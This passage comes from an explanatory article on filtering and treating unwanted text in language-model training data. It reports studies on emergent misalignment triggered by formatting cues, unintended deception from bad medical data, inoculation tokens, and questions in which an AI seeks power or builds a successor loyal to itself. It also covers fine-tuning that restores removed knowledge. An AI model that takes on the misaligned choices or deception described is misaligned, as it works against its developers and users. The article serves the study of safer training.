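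The more likely explanation is that the scores mean different things. Cases made up about a third of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier's training set, but only about 11% of the documents it then had to judge in pretraining and 22% in midtraining, by the rough estimates from earlier. After Elkan's correction for this difference, a score of 0.0105 means a probability of about 0.25% in pretraining and 0.6% in midtraining. Using that threshold for both implies that a miss is about 390 times as bad as a false positive in pretraining and 170 times as bad in midtraining, and nothing suggests that O'Brien and colleagues thought a miss was twice as bad in pretraining. Their classifier also scored long documents in chunks and used the highest score, which isn't the probability that the whole document is a case.

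Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 could even be consistent with a strong preference for recall. Suppose its classifier had learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, and 0.32% of the corpus was harmful. A score of 0.939 would then mean a 4.8% probability that a document is harmful, which is the right threshold if missing a harmful document is 20 times as bad as removing a harmless one. The training mix and the 0.32% are invented, but without the real figures, the raw threshold reveals little about whether the filter favours precision or recall.

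Neither team set its threshold by weighing the harm of false positives against the harm of false negatives, and either number would be of little use with a different classifier.

### Does half the number of misses do half the harm?

The rule treats every missed case as equally harmful, however many others the filter misses. This is true if harm is proportional to the number of cases left in the data. But a model might need a minimum number of examples before it learns a behaviour, or it might learn the behaviour almost completely from a handful.

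The table shows the harm that remains after filtering the corpus of a million responses with 2,000 cases, as a share of the harm with no filter. In the middle row, the first 500 cases do no harm, and harm rises steadily with each case after that. In the bottom row, $k$ cases do $1 - e^{-k/20}$ of the maximum harm, so the first few matter most.

| | 50% recall (1,000 missed) | 95% recall (100 missed) | 99% recall (20 missed) | 99.9% recall (2 missed) |
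|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional harm | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Minimum of 500 cases | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A few cases suffice | 100% | 99% | 63% | 10% |

If harm is proportional to the number of unwanted examples left in the training data, a filter with 95% recall prevents 95% of the harm. If the model needs 500 examples to learn the behaviour, the same filter prevents all of the harm, but a filter with 75% recall would too, and it would remove less good text. If a few examples are enough, the filter with 95% recall prevents less than 1% of the harm.

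When a few examples are enough to teach a model the unwanted behaviour, the developer can also go wrong by deciding item by item. While hundreds of examples remain, removing one more does almost nothing, so no single removal looks worthwhile, even though removing nearly all of them would help a lot. The developer therefore has to compare whole filters rather than individual removals.

### Experiments that vary the share of bad examples

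Most of the recent evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

Some results seem to show a minimum share of bad data below which misalignment doesn't appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples while varying the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had only a mild effect even at 75%. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) saw noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal examples were wrong. Their paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts. It describes the effects of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant in one place, but elsewhere reports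 that dangerous outputs rose by an order of magnitude.

The tests may be partly responsible for these apparent minimums. In the health and code experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an internal feature associated with toxic characters was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, then found the bad behaviour itself by changing the prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code examples, the results were very different:

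| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing the share of bad examples by more than three quarters barely reduced misalignment in GPT-4o, and some remained even at a share of 5%. A lot of bad data seems harmless when models are tested on the standard questions, but results from the questions with the cue suggest that a small amount causes most of the misalignment. A developer who used only the standard questions would probably set the threshold too high.

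The effect of a given share of bad data also depends on the model. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset. When these made up 1% of the data, one honesty score fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 8% in Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate test of deception, Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% with no bad data to 25.0% with 5% bad data, but only to 26.3% with 20%. Llama's rate went up and down, and was higher with 30% bad data than with 50%. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 180 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports the same general pattern, with 1–5% bad data enough to cause substantial dishonesty and only marginal improvements from lowering the share from 50%.

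Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed bad examples directly. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this. Training on a random 5%, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, while training on 1% didn't produce much. The harm was therefore far from proportional to the number of bad examples. However, these datasets contained no good advice to dilute the bad, so a filter that left 295 bad examples among thousands of good ones might still help.

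Paulo and colleagues also found that some bad examples contribute much more to misalignment than others. They estimated each example's influence with a gradient-based method. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Two filters with the same recall could therefore leave very different amounts of harm, depending on which examples they miss.

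The clearest evidence for a minimum share comes from factual knowledge. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained small models on it from scratch. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but 80% of them when the share was 40%. At 20%, even training on each biography about 200 times didn't help. Gu and colleagues propose that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the overall loss most, so it learns a small, dense set of facts only when the set is common enough or the model is large enough to have capacity to spare.

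If somebody is deliberately contaminating the data, a small and nearly constant number of documents can be enough, however large the corpus is.

For a verbal tic, the effect of filtering may be closer to proportional than in these experiments, though none of them tested this. A model that predicts its training text well should use a phrase about as often as the text does in similar contexts, so halving the mentions of goblins in the training data might roughly halve them in the model's output.

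### Choosing a threshold in practice

It is usually best to try several thresholds and train a small model on each filtered dataset, because developers do not know in advance how much each kind of error matters or how the harm varies with the amount of unwanted data left in. The thresholds are best chosen by the share of data they remove, such as 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, because these percentages mean the same thing even if the scores are not calibrated. Each filtered model also needs a baseline trained after removing the same number of items at random.

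The developer then compares how much of the behaviour remains with how much ability the model has lost in the subjects most at risk. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did the most damage in chemistry and biology, so they compared their filters by plotting weapons knowledge against scores in those subjects. When the unwanted behaviour is a habit, the tests should include prompts that resemble the bad training examples, since Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary prompts can miss the habit completely.

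Picking the best of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is, so the developer should retrain at the chosen threshold with new random seeds. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filter setting, which is practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. A threshold that works for a small model may also be too lenient for a large one. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned from data that made up too small a share of the training set for smaller models to learn anything from it.

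Items in the middle of the range can go to a reviewer, either a person or a more expensive model. Suppose a wrong removal costs 1 unit, a miss costs 20, and an accurate review costs half a unit. If $p$ is the probability that an item is unwanted, the expected cost without review is $20p$ for keeping it and $1-p$ for deleting it. A review costs less than keeping the item when $p$ is above 2.5%, and less than deleting it when $p$ is below 50%. The developer should therefore keep items below 2.5%, delete those above 50%, and review the rest. If a review cost more than about 0.95 units, it would never be worthwhile.

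This assumes that the reviewer is right, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding a larger model's judgement made the filter useless. Human reviewers could also cover only a very narrow band of a pretraining corpus. One percent of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining documents is 4.1 million, which would take one person about 34 years of full-time work at a minute per document.

The threshold should usually also differ between training stages, even if the costs of errors don't. To delete every document with at least a 4.8% chance of being a case, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier would need a threshold of about 0.17 in pretraining and 0.08 in midtraining, if the estimated base rates are right. The costs probably differ too. A fine-tuning set may have only a few good answers on a subject, so each wrong removal can matter more. Bad examples may also do more harm late in training, when there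 is less data to dilute them and little further training to correct them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* recommends that developers prioritise checking the data used near the end of training.

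## Choosing what to do with flagged text

The threshold calculation was for a developer who deletes whatever the filter flags. Other treatments keep more of the text, so a wrong flag does less damage and the threshold can be lower. In the earlier example, a miss was 20 times as bad as deleting a good answer, so the threshold was 4.8%. If the developer can instead hide one sentence, which prevents the same harm but does only a quarter as much damage when the flag is wrong, the threshold falls to 0.25/20.25, or about 1.2%.

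Take this answer to a user with a slow laptop, in which only the second sentence is objectionable:

Too many programs start up with your laptop, and they're using up its memory. You can switch off the ones you don't use in the startup settings.

The developer has at least five options:

| Treatment | What the model trains on | What a wrong flag costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Nothing | All three sentences |
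| Hide the tokens | The first and third sentences | Practice at writing one good sentence |
| Rewrite the passage | The same answer, with "These programs use up memory" instead of the goblin | The original wording, and any facts the rewriter drops |
| Add a warning label | All three sentences, with a marker before the second | The model learns to avoid a good sentence in normal use |
| Confine the effect | All three sentences, but they change only a part of the network that the developer later switches off | Nearly everything the three sentences taught |

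Deletion is the simplest treatment, but it discards two useful sentences even when the flag is correct. The model can also still write about goblins in laptops if a user asks, by drawing on the fairy tales and computer manuals it has read.

### Hiding tokens from the loss

Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss on every token. Loss masking excludes the flagged tokens from that loss. The model isn't trained to write the goblin sentence, but it still has that sentence as context when it predicts "Open the startup settings". A stricter version also replaces each flagged token with a blank marker, which removes the sentence from the context.

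Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested loss masking on toxic text. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. When they masked the toxic sentences, the model recognised toxic comments better and wrote less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents without masking.

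In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. With masking, 4.1% of the model's answers contained a name, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. The model still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training, so it had learned a good deal about the authors even though it seldom named them. This would be useful for a habit such as flattery, since a developer may want a model that can recognise flattery without flattering anyone. It is less desirable when the masked text explains how to culture a pathogen, because the model could still learn the method.

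Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for giving flagged tokens a high probability. A wrong flag is worse with this method, because it trains the model not to write something harmless. They had to restrict the penalty to sentences the classifier was almost sure about. Even then, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking.

### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

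The developer first has to identify which tokens to hide. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology. Their models were too small to show much dangerous knowledge, so they used medicine as a stand-in.

The token labels came from a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token as a long list of activations, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the list using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and reconstructs the original list from them. Because so few can be active, many features correspond to something a person can describe, such as "references to health and medical information".

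The labelling had three steps:

1. Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with about 16,000 features. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 features.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above the mean).
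3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the 600 features, and repeated this until nothing changed. This is how a label on "catheter" can spread to the whole of "insert the catheter".

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs less. It is a linear probe on two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, because the words that show whether a "virus" is medical may come after it. Its $F_1$ was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for *Deep Ignorance*. Both scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are noisy.

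### Tokens against documents

Rathi and Radford first compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both filters made the models equally worse at predicting medical text, the token filter did less harm to their prediction of biology text.

They then trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared them by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. It would need about a thirtieth of the computing used for the largest model trained on document-filtered data, and less than a seven-thousandth of that used for the largest model trained with blank markers in place of medical tokens. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

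The document classifier had the higher $F_1$, 0.941, but that score measures how well it labels whole documents. A classifier can correctly label an article about farming as non-medical even though two of its sentences are about salmonella.

Loss may exaggerate the effect because masking acts on it directly. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave the largest models exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions. The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology, but not in other subjects. On ordinary health questions, which the models answered in their own words, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer (the paper gives both tenfold and twentyfold). The models still answered, and one said that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A user may therefore get fluent but wrong medical advice.

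An adversary who can fine-tune the model can restore the removed knowledge. For the largest models, this took roughly nine times as much medical text after token replacement as after document filtering, and about four times as much as after loss masking. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the model's input, and the model evidently learned something from them.

Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with blank markers refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused other questions hardly more often. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, the benefit probably doesn't extend to verbal tics, because the training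 data will contain a word like "goblin" many times in places where it belongs.

### When the labels are poor

To find out how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ and each label flips with probability $r$, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

The classifier was 89% accurate, so flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective. At high error rates, further errors mattered less because less of the filter's effect remained.

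One proposed remedy for a weak classifier is to lower its threshold a long way and train a larger model. To see why this could work, suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 80% of medical tokens at its usual threshold and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. At a much lower threshold, it catches 99% but flags half of everything else. The medical text left in the corpus falls by a factor of 20, while the other text falls only by about half. A large enough model can learn most ordinary subjects from half the text, but it may not learn much medicine from a twentieth of the medical text that used to get through.

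In models of up to 521 million parameters, lower thresholds brought the results closer to the ideal of poor medical prediction and good prediction elsewhere, given enough scale. They also made models of the same size worse at everything. The experiment varied the threshold of Rathi and Radford's best classifier, so it is an extrapolation to say that a lower threshold can make up for a weak classifier. Lowering the threshold also requires plentiful good text. A developer with 300 good answers about animals can't spare half of them, whatever the size of the model.

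Crude labels were less of a problem than random errors. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the token classifier was only slightly worse. They also trained a large classifier on labels from a small, weak one. The large classifier outperformed the small one at the token level but did worse at the document level. A developer who knows only which answers contain a tic might therefore be able to train a classifier that finds the words responsible. Rathi and Radford suspect that their results extend to character traits, but they tested only medicine.

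### Rewriting the passage

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote large amounts of harmful web text to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored each text from 0 (safe) to 5 using both a model judge and a small fine-tuned classifier, and kept the higher score, which favours recall.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 into podcasts, lessons and other formats that explain why the subject is sensitive. Texts that scored 4 or 5 were used to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Llama then turned those dialogues into "moral education" articles about why such requests are harmful. The rewritten web text came to about 100 billion tokens.

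Maini and colleagues added these kinds of data one at a time and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text that scored 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning labels | about 8% |

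They took these measurements after a further round of fine-tuning on maths problems. Before that round, all the models refused nearly every harmful request because they had all been given safety training. The maths fine-tuning weakened the effect of that training, much more so in the model pretrained on the original text.

Deleting everything that scored above 0 made the model *more* likely to comply. Maini and colleagues think this is because it had never learned how to respond to harmful material. The model trained on rewritten text did better than the one trained on the original text, but it also trained on none of the worst texts (scored 4 or 5). No model was trained with only the worst texts removed and the milder ones unchanged, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewriting. The refusals and moral education may have helped mainly because they resemble the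 correct answers to the test.

Rewriting flagged text can lose facts, whether or not the flag was right. One of Maini and colleagues' examples is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture from long ago. The published excerpt of that version does not mention Duluth, 1920 or the souvenir trade. The original caption reported an atrocity without endorsing it, so flagging it would have been a false positive under a narrow definition of harm.

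When prompted, a model trained on the rewritten text can still discuss any facts the rewriter kept, probably in the rewriter's careful tone. The rewriter's other habits can also get into the corpus, so a developer who uses a model to remove one tic should check the rewritten text for new ones.

### Keeping the text with a warning label

Labelled pretraining of this kind goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), who scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trained on all the text and so learned what tends to follow each marker. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

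This reduced the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting the worst documents also worked well. But in two other tests, on avoiding personal information and on following a style guide for Python code, deletion reduced general ability more than any other method tested. The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters.

The model still learns the facts in a harmless sentence wrongly marked "bad", but it becomes less likely to write similar sentences after the "good" marker. If the classifier is biased against a dialect, the model may understand that dialect well but avoid it in normal use.

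The model also learns from correctly labelled text, and the right prompt can bring it out. The most direct way is to put the "bad" marker in the prompt, since the model has learned to follow it with unwanted text. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the marker, but not once people can download the model. Wang and colleagues make this objection to labels in general. Prompts without the marker can work too. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that provoked toxic replies, and the replies were still getting more toxic after ten rounds, although they remained much less toxic than those of a model trained without labels.

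Maini and colleagues used only a warning marker, inserted at random points in each flagged text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can compare several possible continuations and drop the half with the highest predicted probability of being followed by the marker. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the markers were added only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when they were in the pretraining data.

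A newer version labels a whole context instead of a sentence. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when the token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on reckless medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in every prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

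Some of the misbehaviour returned when prompts resembled the training prompts, even without the token. The benefit was also unreliable in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler label, which stated in each training prompt that the assistant gives harmful advice, reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests.

### Confining the effect to part of the network

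In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train the model on flagged text but confine what it learns from that text to a small reserved part of every layer. Their method, selective gradient masking, works on the gradients, which determine how training changes each of the network's parameters. For flagged items, it sets the gradients outside the reserved part to zero, so that only the reserved part changes. The model trains on some clearly acceptable items with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other items train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

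The main advantage over deletion is that text the filter misses has less effect on the model. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unflagged. The finished model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unflagged amount. If they had deleted the flagged text instead, all 144 million unflagged tokens would have had their full effect.

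This happens because the reserved part soon specialises in Spanish. Unflagged Spanish then also relies on that part, so training on it mostly changes parameters that the developer will erase. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less. But Spanish is easy to separate from English, whereas a goblin joke shares nearly all of its vocabulary and grammar with the advice around it.

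With this method, the model still loses what it learned from wrongly flagged text, because that knowledge is removed along with the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of labelling error and found that their method removed more of the model's Spanish than deleting the flagged text did, except when recall was perfect. However, it left the model with worse English than deletion did across most of the range.

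They also used selective gradient masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In general subjects, the resulting model did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it did as well as one trained with 38% less. The equivalent figure for those three subjects was 7% when they deleted only the biology articles, and 67% when they also deleted the articles on the three subjects. Selective gradient masking removed slightly more biology than either kind of deletion.

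The model can use the knowledge stored in the reserved part until the developer erases it, so a developer could keep the full version for trusted users and release the erased one. But in the standard setup, even the full version was poor at biology. Restoring the erased knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as after the stricter deletion. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could paste the missing information into the prompt.

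These experiments removed a language and a school subject. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same approach to behaviour, storing the unwanted behaviour in a small add-on to an existing model. It covers models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the monitors that flag bad behaviour systematically miss some kinds of it rather than making random mistakes. This is a more realistic test for a verbal tic, because a blocklist that omits "kobold" will miss every use of the word.

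## Testing whether filtered pretraining data changes behaviour or only knowledge

Filtering has worked fairly well at removing knowledge, with filtered models scoring close to chance on some tests of dangerous biology and of medicine. Results for behaviour are less consistent. When Maini and colleagues removed all web text that scored as even slightly harmful, the model trained on the rest complied with more harmful requests than one trained on everything.

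In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues note this contrast and explain it by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to act in a certain way, such as writing toxic comments or going along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering can durably remove knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the documents. Propensities "do not require precise knowledge to be exhibited", so a model may pick them up anyway. For example, a model can't work out an obscure chemist's date of birth if it has never read it, but it can probably be rude without having read much rudeness, because it knows the words and what people dislike hearing.

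The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Maini and colleagues' filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples could still draw harmful answers from them. But the two sets of filtered models differed in much more than the target of the filter, so the target may not explain the different results. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also questions whether missing information is the only reason the *Deep Ignorance* models were slow to relearn.

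The hypothesis combines how precisely the target is defined with how few documents contain it. Dangerous biology is precisely defined and rare, while rudeness is vague and common, so comparing them can't show which property matters.

### Removing viruses from protein models

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns from text. It doesn't converse or express opinions, so filtering its training data tests the effect on knowledge almost entirely by itself. Public databases also record which organism each protein comes from, which avoids most of the usual problems with classifiers.

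In October 2026, researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several other institutions published such a test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, and took out 4.8% of the entries in total.

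The loss was selective. One of the tests asks a model to rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compares its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how much the correlation improved between the smallest model and the largest:

| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
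| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Increasing model size improved the filtered models nearly as much as usual on non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much on viral ones. Filtering therefore had a larger effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found with medical text. On this test, the drop in performance on viral proteins was statistically significant only for the two largest models. When Maiwald and colleagues tested the models on filling in hidden amino acids, filtering hurt performance on viral proteins at every model size and hardly changed it on other proteins.

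A much narrower filter had a good part of the broadest filter's effect. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries, raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries and raised the loss by 0.161. The damage from the narrower filters stayed mostly within the virus families they removed, so training on the other families could not make up for a missing one. This fits the idea that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents.

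However, the averages depend heavily on one family. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the measured drop in the largest model's performance at filling in viral proteins, and for several other families the ranking of mutations hardly changed. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had less to remove in the other families.

Further training on the removed kind of data reversed the loss, bringing the models' average performance back to the unfiltered level. Even for the largest model, this took less than half a percent as much data as the original training and at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that some excluded knowledge returns quickly with further training.

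The $80 does not include the cost of finding suitable data, which is low for proteins because most sequences are public. For dangerous biology in text, O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main bottleneck, and cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and questions. Computing is not much of a barrier there either, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the 10,000 training steps in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100. Filtering knowledge out of a downloadable model therefore seems to protect it mainly while the removed material is hard to get.

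Each model was trained only once, for less than a third as many steps as the original models of this design. The models were tested on predicting properties of viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how skill at this relates to the danger of misuse.

### Removing text about AI

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, including many stories in which machines deceive or kill people. If a model learns that AIs behave this way, it might do the same when told that it is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. The unfiltered model came from *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien worked on both papers.

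The keyword filter favoured recall over precision and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents. Some terms were enough on their own to flag a document, such as the names of AI companies and of fictional computers that kill people, or technical words like "transformer", which can also mean a piece of electrical equipment. Otherwise, the filter flagged a document only if it contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from a list of suspicious terms. This list included "kills" and "manipulates" but also "goals", so the filter would probably remove a report on a robot football match.

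Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 of their known examples, so its recall on new documents is unknown. They do not report its precision.

To measure behaviour, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions that cast the model as an AI choosing between two actions. In one, the AI has to design a successor that is loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned choice usually brings the AI more power, freedom or security. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

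They also tried adding text. Language models wrote millions of documents about AIs in situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. In one set the AI does the right thing, and in another it does not. Each set made up about 1% of the training data. No documents were written for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices:

| Pretraining data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, matched questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
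|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AIs | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Filtered, plus aligned AIs | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

A base model has been through only pretraining and midtraining. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, here through supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The post-trained models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

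### Removing bad text or adding good text

Tice and colleagues trained models with every combination of filtering and added aligned text, which lets us separate the two effects. On the matched questions, filtering lowered the base model's rate by 14 percentage points without the added text and by 5 points with it. The added text lowered the rate by 36 points on unfiltered data and by 27 on filtered data. After post-training, filtering lowered the rate by 6 points on its own and by 2 with the added text, while the added text still lowered it by at least 20.

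The paper concludes that filtering isn't worth the effort if a developer can add good examples. That looks right for these questions, but the comparison favours the added text because each matched question had, on average, about 2,800 documents describing an AI that made the aligned choice in a similar situation. The benefit carried over to the textbook questions, although those cover many of the same dangers.

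Stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than the targeted documents. A model apparently needs to read about AIs facing the kind of choice in the test, and developers can only provide such documents for dangers someone has thought of. Filtering might still help with other dangers, but this experiment can't show that.

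The effect of filtering is also less certain than the table suggests. The filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI along with the unfavourable text, so the gain could come from training on less text about AI of any kind. Tice and colleagues repeated other documents to keep the amount of training the same, but they did not compare the result with a model trained after removing text at random. They also trained only one model on each corpus.

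The unfiltered model was also the most inclined to choose whichever option came first. Every question appeared in both orders, so this bias pulls a model's score towards 50%. If a model would choose the misaligned action 31% of the time based on content, but picks the first option regardless of content on a fifth of the questions, it would score about 35%. A bias of that size would explain roughly 4 of the 14 points between the unfiltered and filtered base models. Most prompts showed no more bias than that, so the rest of the gap is probably real.

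It is less clear that the gap reflects a difference in behaviour. A base model that answers one of these questions is predicting what an AI would do, and its prediction depends on what it has read about AIs. On a personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model's, which Tice and colleagues put down to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. A fairer test of propensity would give the model a task in which it could deceive somebody, but they judged their models too weak for that.

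Filtering had little effect on general ability. The average score on seven benchmarks after post-training was 49% for the unfiltered model and 48% for the filtered one. Adding the aligned documents throughout training lowered these averages to 45% with unfiltered data and 47% with filtered data. None of the benchmarks has a separate score for knowledge of machine learning, which a filter that deletes every mention of "large language models" would damage most.

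The models still differed in misalignment after training on another 728 million tokens of ordinary exam questions and Python code, with each model's rate about the same as at the end of post-training. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no choice of pretraining data consistently protected against this.

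The strangest result in the table came from the model trained on *extra* stories about misaligned AIs. It was the worst base model, but after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. This happened only when the extra stories were included throughout pretraining. When they were included only towards the end, the post-trained model was worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues don't have a firm explanation, but they point to an earlier experiment with toxic text.

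### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, training two models at each step.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Another was steering, which finds the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations the other way as the model writes. They also used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts:

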